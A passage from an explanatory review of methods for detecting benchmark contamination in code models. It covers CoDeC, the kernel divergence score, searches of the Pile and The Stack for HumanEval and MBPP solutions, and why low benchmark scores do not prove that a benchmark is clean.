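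As in the date-split experiments, the unseen datasets often differed in kind from the seen ones. Zawalski and colleagues chose unseen datasets that came out after the training data, and news articles, exam questions and a computer's system log differ from GitHub files in many ways besides exposure. A second experiment avoids this problem by measuring the same dataset before and after exposure. The researchers fine-tuned four models on datasets including GitHub code, and the CoDeC score rose above 90% each time. But fine-tuning is a much stronger exposure than one appearance in pretraining.

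CoDeC also responds to related text. After fine-tuning on part of MMLU, a model had a high CoDeC score on MMLU questions it had not been trained on. Zawalski and colleagues consider this useful, because training on very similar questions can also inflate a benchmark score. But it would be a problem for TestGenEval, because a model trained on Django's older tests may gain little from an extra Django test in its context, even if the item it has to predict is new.

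The score also depends on the dataset and the model. Very diverse unseen datasets can reach 60%, while a dataset of near-identical items gets a low score whether or not the model has seen it. This might happen with repetitive unit tests. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b scored above 99% on every dataset because its training for chat had made it poor at continuing ordinary text. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

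The kernel divergence score measures what fine-tuning on the benchmark changes. Choi, Khanov and colleagues (2025), in *How Contaminated Is Your Benchmark?*, represent each item by the model's internal vector for it, z, and calculate the similarity of every pair:

Φᵢⱼ = exp(−γ × ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²)

The constant γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. They then fine-tune the model on the benchmark for one pass and calculate the similarities again, giving Φ′. Their score is:

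S = −Σ |Φᵢⱼ × ln(Φᵢⱼ ÷ Φ′ᵢⱼ)| ÷ √(Σ Φᵢⱼ)

Fine-tuning should rearrange unseen items more than seen ones, so the items in a contaminated benchmark should be rearranged less, giving a score closer to zero. The score gives more weight to pairs of items that were similar before fine-tuning.

One study tested the kernel divergence score on mixtures of text from inside and outside a model's training data, raising the share of training text from 0 to 100% in steps of 5 percentage points. Spearman correlation measures how consistently a score rises with that share, and 1 is perfect. Across collections of Wikipedia articles, books and arXiv papers, the average correlation was 0.990 for the kernel divergence score and 0.966 for plain perplexity.

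Perplexity's near-perfect result is compatible with its poor AUCs on the Pile, because any consistent difference between the seen and unseen texts will make the average rise or fall steadily as the mixture changes, whatever the cause. On the books, the zlib-scaled score had a correlation of −1.000, so it ranked the mixtures in exactly the wrong order. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that dates may reveal which texts in these collections the model had seen, so they repeated the test with training and validation text from six parts of the Pile, where their score averaged 0.944. The six parts did not include GitHub, so it is unclear how well the method works on code.

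### The argument from low scores

Jain and colleagues cited the models' low scores on TestGenEval as further evidence against contamination. Researchers can check this kind of argument by searching open training data.

In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell and colleagues searched the Pile and The Stack for the reference solutions to HumanEval and MBPP. For each solution, they slid a window along the training code and counted the edits needed to turn each stretch into the solution. They then compared the 500 closest matches with the solution using a plagiarism detector that ignores names and spacing. A solution counted as seen if either method gave a perfect score.

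| Benchmark | Solutions with a perfect match in the Pile | Solutions with a perfect match in The Stack |
|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 12.2% | 18.9% |
| MBPP | 3.6% | 20.8% |

The matches are imperfect evidence. In one case, the plagiarism detector gave a perfect score to two functions that do different things, one counting numbers that are at least zero and the other counting numbers that are at most zero. The search also covered only part of each collection, so it could have missed copies in the rest. *TRACER* (2026) sorts items into graded categories by how much of their meaning the training data reveal, instead of dividing them into seen and unseen.

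HumanEval also shows that a benchmark's solutions can match code in a training dataset released before it. Zawalski and colleagues count HumanEval as unseen for models trained on the Pile because it came out after the Pile. But about one in eight of its solutions already had a match in the Pile, since short programs for common tasks often exist before anyone puts them in a benchmark.

A model can score low on a benchmark that is partly contaminated, so a low score does not show that the benchmark is clean. Pythia-12B solved 16 of HumanEval's 164 problems (9.8%). It solved 10 of the 20 problems whose solutions had a match in the Pile, but only 6 of the other 144 (4.2%).

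Stronger models also failed on many problems whose solutions were in their training data. StarCoderBase, an earlier version of StarCoder with 15.5 billion parameters, solved 71.2% of the MBPP problems with a match in The Stack and 33.8% of the others. It still failed on about 30 of the 104 matched MBPP problems and 11 of the 31 matched HumanEval problems. These failures also weaken Majdoub and colleagues' argument that models with memorised fixes would have near-perfect scores.

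Riddell and colleagues describe two problems that StarCoderBase failed, although near-solutions to each appear at least ten times in The Stack. One is to compute the sum n + (n−2) + (n−4) and so on, stopping before the terms become negative. The model added up every whole number below n instead. The other is to find the closest number smaller than n. The reference solution returns n − 1, but the model wrote a more complicated function that used remainders. In both cases, the model had probably been trained on the right program many times without a description connecting it to the task. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that only paired exposure helps large models. *Contamination Means Overestimation?* (2025), which may be a version of the same study, reports a gain of 6% to 22% from paired exposure for writing code.

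Models trained on up to ten planted copies of the MATH test set scored close to the clean models, and accuracy rose sharply only at around 100 copies. Loss, however, fell after just one copy, so at low levels of contamination it was a more sensitive measure than the benchmark score.

Long memorised answers are also harder to reproduce, because a model that samples its output can diverge from the memorised text at any token. Schaeffer and colleagues tested the largest model trained on 316 copies, raising the sampling temperature, which controls randomness, from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell by about 45% for solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% for solutions of 400 tokens. TestGenEval's test files have hundreds of lines, so a model could have memorised much of one and still fail to write it out.

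Low scores would be better evidence against contamination for a benchmark with short answers and many public copies, such as HumanEval. One might expect a model trained on all the copies that Matton and colleagues found on GitHub, with the solutions attached, to do well, although the effect would depend on the model's size and the rest of its training data. Nobody has published a similar count of public copies for TestGenEval's tests.

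A low score limits how many points contamination can have added, but the effect can still be large relative to the score. Pythia-12B scored 9.8 on HumanEval, and removing the matched problems lowered its score by 5.6 points. That is more than half of the score, enough to distort a comparison with another weak model.
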